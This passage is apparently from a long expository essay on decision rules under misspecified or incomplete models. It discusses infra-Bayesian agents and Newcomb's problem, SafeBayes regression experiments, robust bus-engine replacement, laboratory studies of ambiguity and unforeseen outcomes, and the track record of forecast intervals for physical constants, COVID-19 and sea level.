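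Other environments reward the agent for being predictable. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing 1. The opaque box contains 10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, taking only the opaque box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 2. With these payoffs, taking only the opaque box is better whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55 per cent.

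An ordinary maxmin agent wrongly takes both boxes, because it considers that the opaque box may be full or empty and finds that taking one box could earn 0 while taking both earns at least 1. Aryal and colleagues cite a result by James Bell and others that agents that learn the values of actions by experience can converge only to policies that remain optimal once the environment expects them. Such agents therefore can't converge to taking one box against an accurate predictor, because an agent whose opaque box is full earns 1 more by taking both.

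Diffractor and Vanessa solve the problem with what they call the Nirvana trick. They turn each possible prediction into a separate environment and add an imaginary, enormous reward, Nirvana, for any action that contradicts the prediction. With a perfect predictor, the values are:

| Policy | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | Nirvana | 10 |
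| Take both | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

Nature minimises the agent's reward, so it always chooses the environment that predicts the agent correctly. The agent therefore takes one box and earns 10. The version with an infinite reward works only for policies that don't randomise.

Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* extends the approach to agents that face such problems repeatedly. One of its theorems relates optimal behaviour in the transformed problem to optimal behaviour in the original. The theorem requires pseudocausality, which roughly means that the environment does not respond to what the agent would have done in situations its policy never leads to.

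### How much the guarantees are worth

Unlike the bounds for slightly wrong linear formulas, these regret bounds have no permanent term for the model's error, partly because the benchmark is lower. Suppose the chance of success alternates between 0.9 and 0.5 and the sure payment is 0.6. An agent whose hypothesis is that the chance is at least 0.5 takes the payment in every round and has no regret. It would earn 0.7 on average by always buying, and 0.75 by buying only in the good rounds and taking the payment in the others.

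Adding narrower hypotheses helps, because the agent's regret is measured against the most favourable true one. If its list contains "at least 0.00", "at least 0.01", up to "at least 1.00", and the chance is always 0.7, the relevant guarantee is 0.70. Going from two hypotheses to 101 adds only about 3.9 to the limit on β. But when the chance alternates, no true hypothesis on such a list guarantees more than the sure payment of 0.60. To do better, someone has to add a hypothesis about the alternation, such as "at least 0.9 in every other round". The agent can then take the payment in the rounds this hypothesis leaves open, which guarantees it an average of 0.75.

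Someone must therefore decide which regularities to list, and the theorems provide no method for doing so. Kosoy suggests starting from an ordinary model of the problem and dividing its unknown quantities into those that stay fixed, which become the hypothesis, and those that may change, which nature chooses. Gelb describes how hypotheses can also arise when the agent merges states that it lacks the resources to distinguish. If it treats tickets with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 as a single kind, it gets a set of chances from 0.5 to 0.9. Both methods are sensible, but they need a model that is roughly right about what can vary.

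The theory also takes the list of outcomes as given. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, the agent knows every possible observation in advance and calculates its reward from the action and the observation, so "anything may happen" means only that any listed outcome may happen. "At least 0.5" can be true of a ticket that carries the unsuspected debt of 10, and the agent will still buy it. If the sure payment carries the debt instead, even the guarantee of 0.45 fails.

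## Computer experiments with wrong or incomplete models

A regret bound is an upper limit on an agent's loss, but the actual loss in a given problem may be much smaller. Researchers can measure that loss in a simulation because they write the true environment themselves and know the best possible choice in it. The results depend on what they withhold from the agent. It may have no model of the true environment, give the right model too little weight, or have too little data to estimate the right model well, and an agent that copes with one of these problems may fail under another.

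### Regression with uneven noise

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) tested Bayesian averaging with a set of models that are all false. Each model predicts a quantity y as a weighted sum of some variables, plus random noise. The models use between 0 and 50 variables, and all of them assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

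In the simulated world it does not. For each observation, the computer tosses a fair coin. On heads, y and all the variables are exactly 0, which makes the observation easy to predict. On tails, the variables are independent draws from a normal distribution, and

y = 0.1 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise with variance 0.05.

The best-fitting model uses the first four variables. It has the right formula for the average of y, and its noise variance of 0.025 is correct on average over the two kinds of observation. An agent that settled on this model would predict y as accurately as possible. The ticket buyer with models 0.2 and 0.6, by contrast, could settle on its best-fitting model and still make the wrong choice. The four-variable model's prior probability is also about 42 times that of the 50-variable model.

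As observations accumulated, Bayesian averaging moved most of the weight to models with more and more variables. Grünwald and van Ommen called its forecasts of y over 30 runs "dismal", and the agent also overestimated their accuracy. When the researchers made the noise constant, the same method did excellently, and adding another 50 useless variables made practically no difference. With uneven noise, the agent eventually recovered, but it needed many more observations with 100 variables than with 50.

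The failure comes from averaging the models. At an easy observation all the variables are 0, so the models give nearly the same forecast for y, whatever their weights on the variables. At a hard observation their forecasts differ. The averaged forecast is therefore narrow at the easy points and wide at the hard ones, which matches the true noise better than any single model can.

Suppose the averaged forecast has a variance of 0.005 at the easy points and 0.08 at the hard ones, where wrong weights on the variables add 0.03 to its mean squared error.

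| Forecast | Log loss, easy points | Log loss, hard points | Average log loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | −0.93 | 0.07 | −0.43 | 0.025 |
| Average of many models | −1.73 | 0.16 | −0.79 | 0.040 |

Log loss can be negative here because y is continuous and its probability density can exceed 1. The average clearly has the lowest log loss, the only score that affects the models' weights under Bayes' rule. But the average's squared error is 60 per cent higher than the best model's, and not much better than the 0.045 of an agent that always predicts 0.

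Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, and it would be nearly impossible if the agent's assumptions were right. If one of the models, drawn from the prior, had generated the data, the probability that the average's total log loss is lower than that model's by K or more would be at most e^(−K). This is because the probability the average gives to the data, divided by the probability the true model gives it, has an expected value of 1, so the ratio is rarely large. In one run, the average's total log loss was more than 30 lower than the best model's after about 90 observations, which should happen less than once in ten trillion runs.

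### How far slower learning repairs it

Tempering, with a learning rate η below 1, gives the complex models less credit for their early success. The agent still has to find a suitable η. Grünwald and van Ommen use the Safe Bayesian algorithm, or SafeBayes, which tries 25 values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value it goes through the data in order and adds up

Σ [average log loss of a single model drawn from the tempered posterior],

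with one term for each observation and the posterior based only on earlier observations. It then picks the η with the lowest total. Because this score judges the models one at a time, a set of bad models can't earn a good score by having their errors offset one another.

SafeBayes fixed most of the problem. It soon found the right number of variables. With uneven noise, it needed about twice as many observations to reach the same squared error as with constant noise, which is about the best one could hope for because half the observations are identical and provide little information. With constant noise, it did slightly worse than ordinary averaging. In a related example with curves instead of separate variables, it chose an η of about 0.4 after 100 observations.

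More conventional ways of choosing η did not work reliably. Grünwald and van Ommen also tested a single 50-variable model, in which tempering amounts to shrinking the variables' weights towards zero. They chose the amount of shrinkage by empirical Bayes, which picks the value that makes the data most probable. This did best of all the methods when the noise was constant but failed when it was uneven. In the longer first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report that cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held back from the fitting, also fails in this kind of problem if it scores log loss. If it scores squared error and the noise variance is fixed, it is very similar to SafeBayes.

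SafeBayes would not help the ticket buyer when the true chance is 0.42, because the buyer's best-fitting model leads to the wrong choice. In the *Supplementary material* to the 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen list other problems that slower learning can't solve. For example, a prior may put too little weight near the best-fitting model, or the user may need forecasts for several purposes that no single model serves well. Reordering the data can also change SafeBayes's answer.

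Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen". The problem was smaller but persisted when they moved the easy points away from zero and added a little noise to them. The trend from 50 to 100 variables suggests that averaging would fail forever with infinitely many, but they did not prove this. The experiment is still strong evidence against the common assumption that Bayesian averaging over false models will at least find the best of them in reasonable time.

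### When the estimates are merely uncertain

In *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021) tested the maxmin rule on an investment problem that the economist John Rust made well known in 1987. Each month, the manager of a bus fleet either maintains a bus, at a cost that rises with its mileage, or replaces the engine, which costs 50 and resets the mileage to zero. The manager doesn't know exactly how far the buses will run and must estimate this from past months.

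The ordinary rule treats the estimated frequencies as true. The robust rule plans for the worst distribution that a statistical test would not reject at a confidence level ω. An ω of 0 gives the ordinary rule, and an ω of 1 admits every distribution over the mileage increases seen so far. Blesch and Eisenhauer used Rust's records of 37 buses, with 4,292 monthly observations, but calibrated the test as if the manager had only 55, the average number for each mileage level. They also raised the costs above Rust's estimates, because otherwise mileage would have had little effect on the decision.

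The estimated chance that a bus runs more than 10,000 miles in a month is 1.2 per cent. In the worst case with ω = 0.95, it rises to 2.5 per cent. This makes the robust manager keep engines longer. At 75,000 miles, the robust manager has a 43 per cent chance of keeping the engine, compared with 25 per cent for the ordinary manager.

If the worst case at ω = 0.95 is true, the ordinary manager does about 14 per cent worse than it expected. That figure overstates the harm done by the ordinary rule, because heavier use raises costs whatever the manager does. In a direct comparison, the rule with ω = 0.95 beats the ordinary one only if the truth is at least as bad as the worst case for ω = 0.5. If the estimate is only moderately wrong, the ordinary rule therefore costs less than the one that guards against error.

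Blesch and Eisenhauer then asked which ω a manager should choose before seeing any data. They took an evenly spaced grid of possible true distributions, drew 100 samples of 55 months from each, and calculated each rule's average performance under each distribution.

| Standard for judging the rules | Best ω |
|---|---|
| Highest payoff in the least favourable case | 0.36 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.1 |
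| Highest average payoff, all cases weighted equally | 0 |

Even a manager who cares only about the least favourable case should therefore use a much smaller set of distributions than the conventional 95 per cent level gives. Blesch and Eisenhauer put the least-favourable payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, so that comparison shows which ω is best but not how much money it saves.

A simpler example in the same paper shows why moderate caution can be best. Someone draws 50 balls from an urn, with replacement, and guesses the share of black balls. The penalty is the square of the error. The guess is a weighted average of the observed share and one half. Putting a weight of about 0.87 on the observed share gives the best result in the worst case, and about 0.96 gives the best average result over all possible urns. Ignoring the data would protect against bad luck in the draw but not against an urn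 that is nearly all black.

In both problems the agent has an adequate model but too little data. The simulated buses follow one fixed distribution over the same few monthly mileage increases, and with enough months the ordinary manager's estimates would converge on it. The only structural error is in the robust rule, which allows the distribution to differ at each mileage although the same one applies to all. Neither rule allows for an increase that has never occurred in the data.

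### An infra-Bayesian agent in two bandit problems

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on two bandit problems, each with two actions. In the first problem, each action gives a reward of 1 or 0. The chance of a reward of 1 may change in any way from round to round, but it stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for action 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for action 2. The agent is given these ranges and always picks action 2, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.4.

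Each rival Bayesian agent had a single model, with each action's chance set at one end of its range. An agent certain that the chances are 0.7 and 0.4 always picks action 1, and if they are actually 0.3 and 0.8, it loses an average of 0.5 a round compared with the better action. The infra-Bayesian agent picks action 2 and never loses more than 0.3 a round on average. However, as Aryal and colleagues concede, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also pick action 2, since it would put the average chances at 0.5 and 0.6. The experiment therefore shows that an agent certain of one false model can do worse than the infra-Bayesian agent, but it is only weak evidence against Bayesian averaging.

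The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing in this problem. If the chances stay at 0.7 and 0.4, it loses 0.3 a round forever. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct because an opponent might be using action 1 as a lure. But an algorithm for adversarial bandits would gradually move to action 1, with or without an opponent.

The second problem includes a trap. One action succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the actions differ only in these probabilities. In a risky world, the action with the higher success probability also occasionally loses 1,000. The reported losses imply that this happens 1 per cent of the times that action is chosen, and that each run lasts 100 rounds. Choosing it in a risky world therefore yields 9.6 less on average than choosing the other action.

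The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. Greedy agents pick the action with the highest expected reward, while Thompson agents use Thompson sampling. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and plans for the worse case.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
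|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

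When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and both typically use the trapped action once. A greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior typically uses it about 64 times. When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent avoids the better action in nearly every round, and its median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian.

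The Bayesian agent fails only if its prior is badly wrong. An agent that knows which action succeeds more often values that action at 0.7 − 10r, where r is the probability that the world is risky, and values the other at 0.3. It therefore chooses the first action only if r is below 4 per cent. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 10 per cent for r would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, even though the true share of risky worlds was 99 per cent.

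### A wrong prior and a missing environment

Both kinds of agent had the risky world among their hypotheses, although Aryal and colleagues present their results as evidence of robustness when models are misspecified. The greedy Bayesian mistakenly gave that world a weight of 1 per cent, but a single loss of 1,000 corrects this completely, because no safe world could produce such a loss. The agent does badly mainly because the loss takes an average of 100 uses of the trapped action to occur, and the run is over by then.

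The result changes if the agent has only the two safe models, runs for 1,000 rounds in a risky world, and records a loss of 1,000 as an ordinary failure. The trapped action still succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so the agent's record contains no evidence against it.

| Agent, over 1,000 rounds in a risky world | Approximate expected regret |
|---|---|
| Greedy Bayesian, risky world given 1% | 960 |
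| Greedy Bayesian, risky world missing | 9,600 |
| Infra-Bayesian, risky world missing | 9,600 |

The agent with a poor prior stops losing after its first catastrophe, and the other two never stop. The infra-Bayesian agent has no advantage here because its worst case now comes from a set that contains only safe worlds. It would need a broader hypothesis that allows large losses from either action, and someone would have to think of including it.

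The simulation of Newcomb's problem in the same paper doesn't test a missing environment either, because the agent starts with the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Aryal and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, restricted to finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and decisions without lasting effects. It succeeds as a proof of concept, since it shows that such an agent can be built and behaves as the theory predicts.

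### How common such worlds are

A simulation can prove that a failure exists and measure it in the world its designers chose, but it can't show how often such worlds occur. How well a decision rule performs overall often depends on that frequency. In the trap problem, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 39 higher than that of the Bayesian with a 1 per cent prior when worlds are mostly safe, and 600 lower when they are mostly risky. If these figures are typical of each kind of world, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowers regret on average when more than about 6 per cent of worlds are risky. Aryal and colleagues simulated shares of 1 and 99 per cent, and their results give no reason to consider either share more realistic.

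The size of the catastrophe matters just as much. At a frequency of 1 per cent, a loss of 30 instead of 1,000 would leave the trapped action worth 0.40 a round, more than the 0.30 from the alternative. The infra-Bayesian agent should then choose the "trap" in both kinds of world, and the experiment would not distinguish the two methods.

For regression, there is some evidence from real data. In 2014 Grünwald and van Ommen wrote that whether similar failures occur in real data "needs further study". By 2017 they could cite work by Rianne de Heide in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed ordinary Bayesian methods on several real data sets. These results make the failure harder to dismiss as a curiosity, but they don't show how common it is, because we don't know how many other data sets would have shown no difference.

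## Experiments with people and the record of forecasts

In a simulation, the designer decides how wrong the agent's models are. Records of past forecasts show how often real models were wrong, and experiments show whether people treat ambiguity and misspecification differently when money is at stake.

Experiments can't show which rule people ought to follow. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call their approach "purely normative" and say they are not trying to detect concern about misspecification in anyone's choices. Their criterion could be good advice even if nobody followed it. But the experiments matter to anyone who uses such a rule to explain behaviour, as Lanzani does with taxpayers.

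### Paying to avoid a wrong set of models

Misspecification cannot arise with Ellsberg's urn, so Aydogan, Berger and colleagues used piles of card decks in *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (2023). They drew a deck from a pile and then a card from that deck. Participants won €20 if the card was the colour they had chosen, black or red.

In one version of the experiment, the typical decks were entirely black or entirely red. In the other, they were 25 or 75 per cent black. Each version had three piles:

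- Risk: half the decks were of each kind.
- Ambiguity: all the decks were of these two kinds, in unknown proportions.
- Misspecification: at least half the decks were of these two kinds, in unknown proportions, and the others could have any composition.

Participants chose repeatedly between a pile and a sure amount, which showed how much each pile was worth to them. One choice counted for real money.

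The 125 students in the main experiment gave up an average of 8.4 per cent of the expected payoff of €10 to avoid ambiguity, and a further 5.3 per cent to avoid misspecification. These add up to 13.7 per cent, but a direct comparison of the risk and misspecification piles gives 10.5 per cent, apparently because the averages cover slightly different sets of answers. The effect of misspecification is therefore small, and with the 25/75 decks it is only weakly significant.

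The table shows how much less, in euros, the students valued each pile than a single deck with equal numbers of black and red cards. It also shows this difference for a risk-neutral maxmin agent that considers every pile that fits the description.

| Pile | Students, 0/100 decks | Maxmin, 0/100 decks | Students, 25/75 decks | Maxmin, 25/75 decks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.10 | 0 | 1.40 | 0 |
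| Ambiguity | 1.18 | 10 | 1.81 | 5 |
| Misspecification | 1.71 | 10 | 2.10 | 7.50 |

The students were much closer to averaging than to this form of maxmin. With the 25/75 decks, two thirds of their discount for the misspecification pile already appeared for the risk pile, where the odds were known and the chance of winning was exactly one half. Neither rule explains that part of the discount. The students may have disliked a bet with two stages.

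Aydogan and colleagues checked this with 84 actuaries, who could win €200, though only one in ten was paid. The actuaries showed no significant dislike of two stages with known odds, but they still gave up about 13 per cent of the expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and misspecification together. In an online experiment, 740 people each saw only one of the three kinds of pile, and they gave up 11 per cent. The distinction therefore doesn't seem to come from poor arithmetic or from seeing the piles side by side.

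About 20 per cent of the students chose as expected utility predicts, and another 8 per cent reacted only to the number of stages. The remaining 72 per cent treated at least some unknown odds differently from known ones.

The payments still weren't sensible, because a participant could have tossed a fair coin to choose the colour. That would have given a chance of exactly one half with any deck, including one that nobody had described. The experiment also deals only with wrong probabilities. Every card was black or red and paid €20 or nothing, so no participant risked an outcome that was missing from the list of possible outcomes. Aydogan and colleagues suspect that misspecification matters more outside the laboratory, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

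Bayesian averaging doesn't describe people especially well either. In *Weighting Models*, Aina and Schneider (2025) gave participants several models that could explain the same data. The most common way of updating was to give full weight to the model that fitted best. In the ticket problem, someone who did this would put the chance of success at 0.6 after a single success and 0.2 after a single failure, while Bayesian averaging gives 0.5 and 0.33. They would be certain of one model after one round, whereas Bayesian averaging usually needs a long record.

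### Beliefs after a surprise

*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) tested reverse Bayesianism, Karni and Vierø's rule that a discovery should leave the odds between the old possibilities unchanged. The team's 2021 working paper describes two experiments.

In the first experiment, 344 people in Germany watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. They estimated the probability of each prize without knowing how many balls of each kind the urn held. The experimenters then brought out a second urn with 15 balls, revealed a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, and poured the balls into the first urn. The true probabilities of the old prizes fell from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.32 and 0.48, but their ratio stayed the same, as the rule requires.

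On average, the participants' ratio also stayed about the same. The researchers found no significant change in three of the four groups, and the average change in the fourth was tiny. Only about 20 per cent of participants kept precisely the same ratio, while 45 per cent raised it and 36 per cent lowered it, usually by a little.

This is good evidence that people can apply the rule when they can see that it is right. Adding new balls to an urn plainly leaves the old ones unchanged. The objections to reverse Bayesianism concern cases such as the unexpected second tenant or the surprise party, where, unlike with the urn, someone has to judge what the discovery leaves unchanged. Becker and colleagues later added a situation in which the whole regime might change, and report that people then eventually abandoned their old view of the odds for a completely different one.

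The first experiment also shows that people rarely set aside probability for unknown outcomes. At the start, 193 participants, about half the total, learned that the researchers might add new prizes. Only 6 of them gave the known prizes probabilities that summed to less than one before the second urn appeared, and 27 did afterward. However, the researchers had not asked them about unknown prizes, and some may have assumed that their answers should sum to one.

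In the second experiment, each of 174 people in Britain drew 30 marbles from a virtual urn of 100 and, after each draw, estimated how many marbles had colours they hadn't yet seen. These estimates fell as the draws continued, but about a third of the participants still expected another colour at the end. This wasn't unreasonable, because a colour with three marbles has a 40 per cent chance of not appearing in 30 draws. De Morgan's rule would give a new colour a probability of 1/31 on the next draw.

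The contrast suggests that people think of unknown outcomes mostly when someone asks about them, although the two experiments differ in other ways. Being surprised once also did little to make people expect further surprises. Participants whose first urn held four colours did not expect more new colours in later urns than those whose first urn held two. The researchers point out that this may be rational, since the first urn gave no direct information about the others.

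In the first experiment, participants who knew that new prizes might appear asked for about 137 tokens to give up a draw, while the others asked for about 110. A theory of caution would not predict this result, and the researchers conclude that people viewed the unknown with hope rather than fear. They add that people tend to value uncertain things more when asked for a selling price, so the effect might disappear if participants had to buy the draw. The result still counts against the assumption that everyone facing an unknown outcome imagines a bad one.

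### Beliefs that people do not act on

In Lanzani's tax example, a worker assumes that one rate applies to every income. Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky (2020), in *Measuring "Schmeduling"*, looked for this belief among American taxpayers. They paid people for accurate forecasts of the income tax due at various incomes, and estimated that 43 per cent of people apply their own average rate to other incomes. This mistake makes extra work look more attractive than it is.

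Fewer people act on the simplified belief than hold it. Lanzani attributes this gap to people's distrust of their own model, but other explanations also fit. People may make mistakes, or may not have had a definite belief until someone asked for one. Wolff and Folli (2024) note that people in economic experiments choose the best response to their own stated beliefs surprisingly rarely. If such gaps are common where doubt about a tax model plays no part, the gap among taxpayers is only weak evidence of that doubt. A better test would vary how well the flat-rate model fits people's past tax bills and check whether those with the worst fit rely on it least.

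### How often stated ranges fail

Forecasters and scientists often publish a range along with their best estimate. Once the truth is known, anyone can check whether the range contained it.

Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff (1986) did this for physics in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*. They compared old measurements and recommended values with later, more accurate ones, and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. The speed of light shows how this can happen:

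| Recommended value | Kilometres per second | Stated error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond Birge, 1929 | 299,796 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Raymond Birge, 1941 | 299,776 | 4 | 16.5 |
| Modern value | 299,792.458 | none, by definition | none |

The estimate got worse after twelve more years of evidence because the newer measurements, though they agreed well with one another, were all too low. Agreement among several methods or models therefore doesn't show that the truth lies among them.

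Henrion and Fischhoff attribute part of the difficulty to systematic errors, such as those caused by a flaw in an instrument. Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal these errors, so physicists have to judge how large they might be. This is similar to choosing λ or the width of a credal set, and even experts with excellent data tended not to be cautious enough.

The record of epidemic forecasts is much larger. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research groups and combined them into an ensemble. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Estee Cramer, Evan Ray and colleagues (2022) found that the ensemble was the most consistently accurate forecaster of deaths. A third of the 27 individual models they compared did no better than a naive baseline.

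Forecasts of cases were less reliable. Velma Lopez, Estee Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million of them from 24 teams in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. Ensembles again did best overall. But as cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed warning, the share of outcomes inside the 95% intervals fell below 50%.

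An ensemble can't fully prevent this, though it helps when some models forecast too many cases and others too few. If no model gives more than a 2.5 per cent chance to cases rising above some level, no weighted average of the models does either. The maxmin guarantee is also limited by which models are included.

Worst-case assumptions can fail in the same way. According to the working paper on reverse Bayesianism, the investment bank Lehman Brothers assumed in 2005 that house prices would at worst fall by 5 per cent over three years and then recover. A maxmin agent with that set of models would have considered itself cautious while planning for no larger fall.

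### A good total from an incomplete model

Climate science also relies heavily on groups of models, and some of its projections are now old enough to check. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era*, examined a projection that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in the mid-1990s. Its middle estimate was a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and the sea rose by about 9.

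The projected total was off by only about 1 centimetre, but the projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by about 2 centimetres. Errors elsewhere must have offset part of this error. Scientists then knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilise the Antarctic ice from below.

One case is too few to estimate a miss rate, but this one shows that a forecast can succeed even when its model lacks an important process. In such a case, a record of successes is a poor guide to the later decades, because the effect of melting ice could grow faster than the errors that happened to offset it.

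In macroeconomics, the blog *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) reports that major institutions' forecasts err in ways that change with the economic regime. It also says central banks are replacing fan charts, which show a range of outcomes with probabilities, with scenarios. The banks are thus more candid about what they don't know. But a scenario with no stated probability has no miss rate, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the banks' judgement is improving.

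### What a miss does to a 95% guarantee

Suppose a ticket buyer's 95% interval for the chance of success runs from 0.5 to 0.6. The buyer applies the maxmin rule to this interval and buys, because even 0.5 is better than the sure 0.45. Suppose also that the chance is exactly 0.5 when the interval holds and 0.1 when it fails. If the interval holds with probability c, the ticket is worth

0.5 × c + 0.1 × (1 − c).

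| How often the 95% interval holds | Value of the ticket | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.48 | buy |
| 87.5% | 0.45 | either |
| 50% | 0.30 | refuse |

The buyer can therefore tolerate a miss rate of 12.5 per cent, two and a half times the stated rate. At the miss rate of the worst COVID-19 waves, buying loses at least 0.15 a round. How bad the misses are also matters. If the chance were still 0.44 when the interval failed, buying would be right even at a miss rate of 50 per cent.

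A decision that relies on several intervals is more fragile. If ten independent intervals each have a 95 per cent chance of containing the outcome, all ten will do so about 60 per cent of the time. If each has a 50 per cent chance, all ten will do so about once in a thousand times. In practice, misses tend to occur together, because a new variant raises cases in many states at once. A hospital network that plans to borrow beds from its neighbours may then find that every neighbour's forecast has failed in the same week.

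Widening the intervals is the obvious remedy, but a planner who always used the wider ones would prepare for emergencies in quiet months too. If errors are normally distributed around the forecast, a 95% interval that contains only half the outcomes has to become about 2.9 times as wide to contain 95% of them. In Blesch and Eisenhauer's experiment with bus engines, the conventional 95% level was already too cautious because the data came from one fixed distribution, whereas 95% intervals were far too narrow for an epidemic that was changing quickly.

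An average miss rate hides this difference. Suppose cases grow rapidly in one week out of five, and the intervals hold 50 per cent of the time in those weeks and 95 per cent in the others. Overall, they hold 86 per cent of the time, which looks like a modest shortfall. In the ticket problem, that is just low enough to make buying a mistake on average, although buying is right in four weeks out of five. The agent would do better to recognise the bad weeks than to use one corrected figure for every week.

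### Why the record cannot price the next omission

To evaluate a missing outcome, an agent needs to know how likely it is and how large the loss would be. Records of forecasts provide neither, because they include a miss only if someone defined a quantity and stated a range for it, and someone later measured the result. Weekly cases and the speed of light are both numbers, so the forecasters were aware of every possible result, and their errors were due to misspecification rather than unawareness.

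The Forecast Hub began in April 2020, after the pandemic had started. Its record therefore includes thousands of forecasts that missed the size of the epidemic, but not the failure of most economic forecasts made in 2019 to allow for a pandemic at all. Becker and colleagues had not allowed for one either. They had planned to test 300 people in their second experiment on unforeseen events, but the pandemic stopped them at 174.

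A longer record of forecasts doesn't help if the forecasts are about the wrong quantity. Suppose the ticket buyer has checked a thousand intervals for the success rate, and exactly 950 of them held. This is excellent evidence about the success rate but no evidence about the unsuspected debt of 10, because no interval referred to it. Once somebody discovers the debt, the buyer can count how often it occurs and add it to the models, but the next omission will then be something else.

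An agent could instead count its past surprises. Schipper cites Simon Grant and John Quiggin's argument that people who have often discovered new possibilities should infer that more remain. This seems right, and an agent can use rules such as De Morgan's to turn the inference into a probability. But those rules assume that the order of discoveries doesn't matter. That assumption is much less reasonable for the history of technology or finance, where one discovery often leads to others, than for marbles drawn from one urn.

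Even a reliable rate of surprises doesn't measure how large the losses from them will be. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent catch-all, the agent buys the ticket if the unknown outcome is worth more than −0.5. Suppose the agent has lost 0.2 on each of 19 surprises and buys because it expects the next to be similar. If it loses 10 on the twentieth, the average loss rises to 0.69, and it refuses the same ticket. The agent could not have predicted this loss from the first 19 surprises, and the new average doesn't limit how much it can lose on the twenty-first.

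The known past omissions are also a biased sample, because somebody had to notice them, be able to describe them afterwards and survive to record them. A firm destroyed by an unforeseen event usually stops publishing forecasts, and a slow harm that nobody has connected to its cause isn't in the record yet.

Frydman et al. quote Knight's description of true uncertainty as arising from change that cannot "by any method be reduced to an objective, quantitatively determinate probability". This description fits an outcome that nobody has listed, because there are no past cases of it to count. It is too strong for forecasting errors in general, because the rate at which outcomes fall outside a forecaster's ranges is objective, and a forecaster who ignores that rate will keep publishing ranges that are too narrow.
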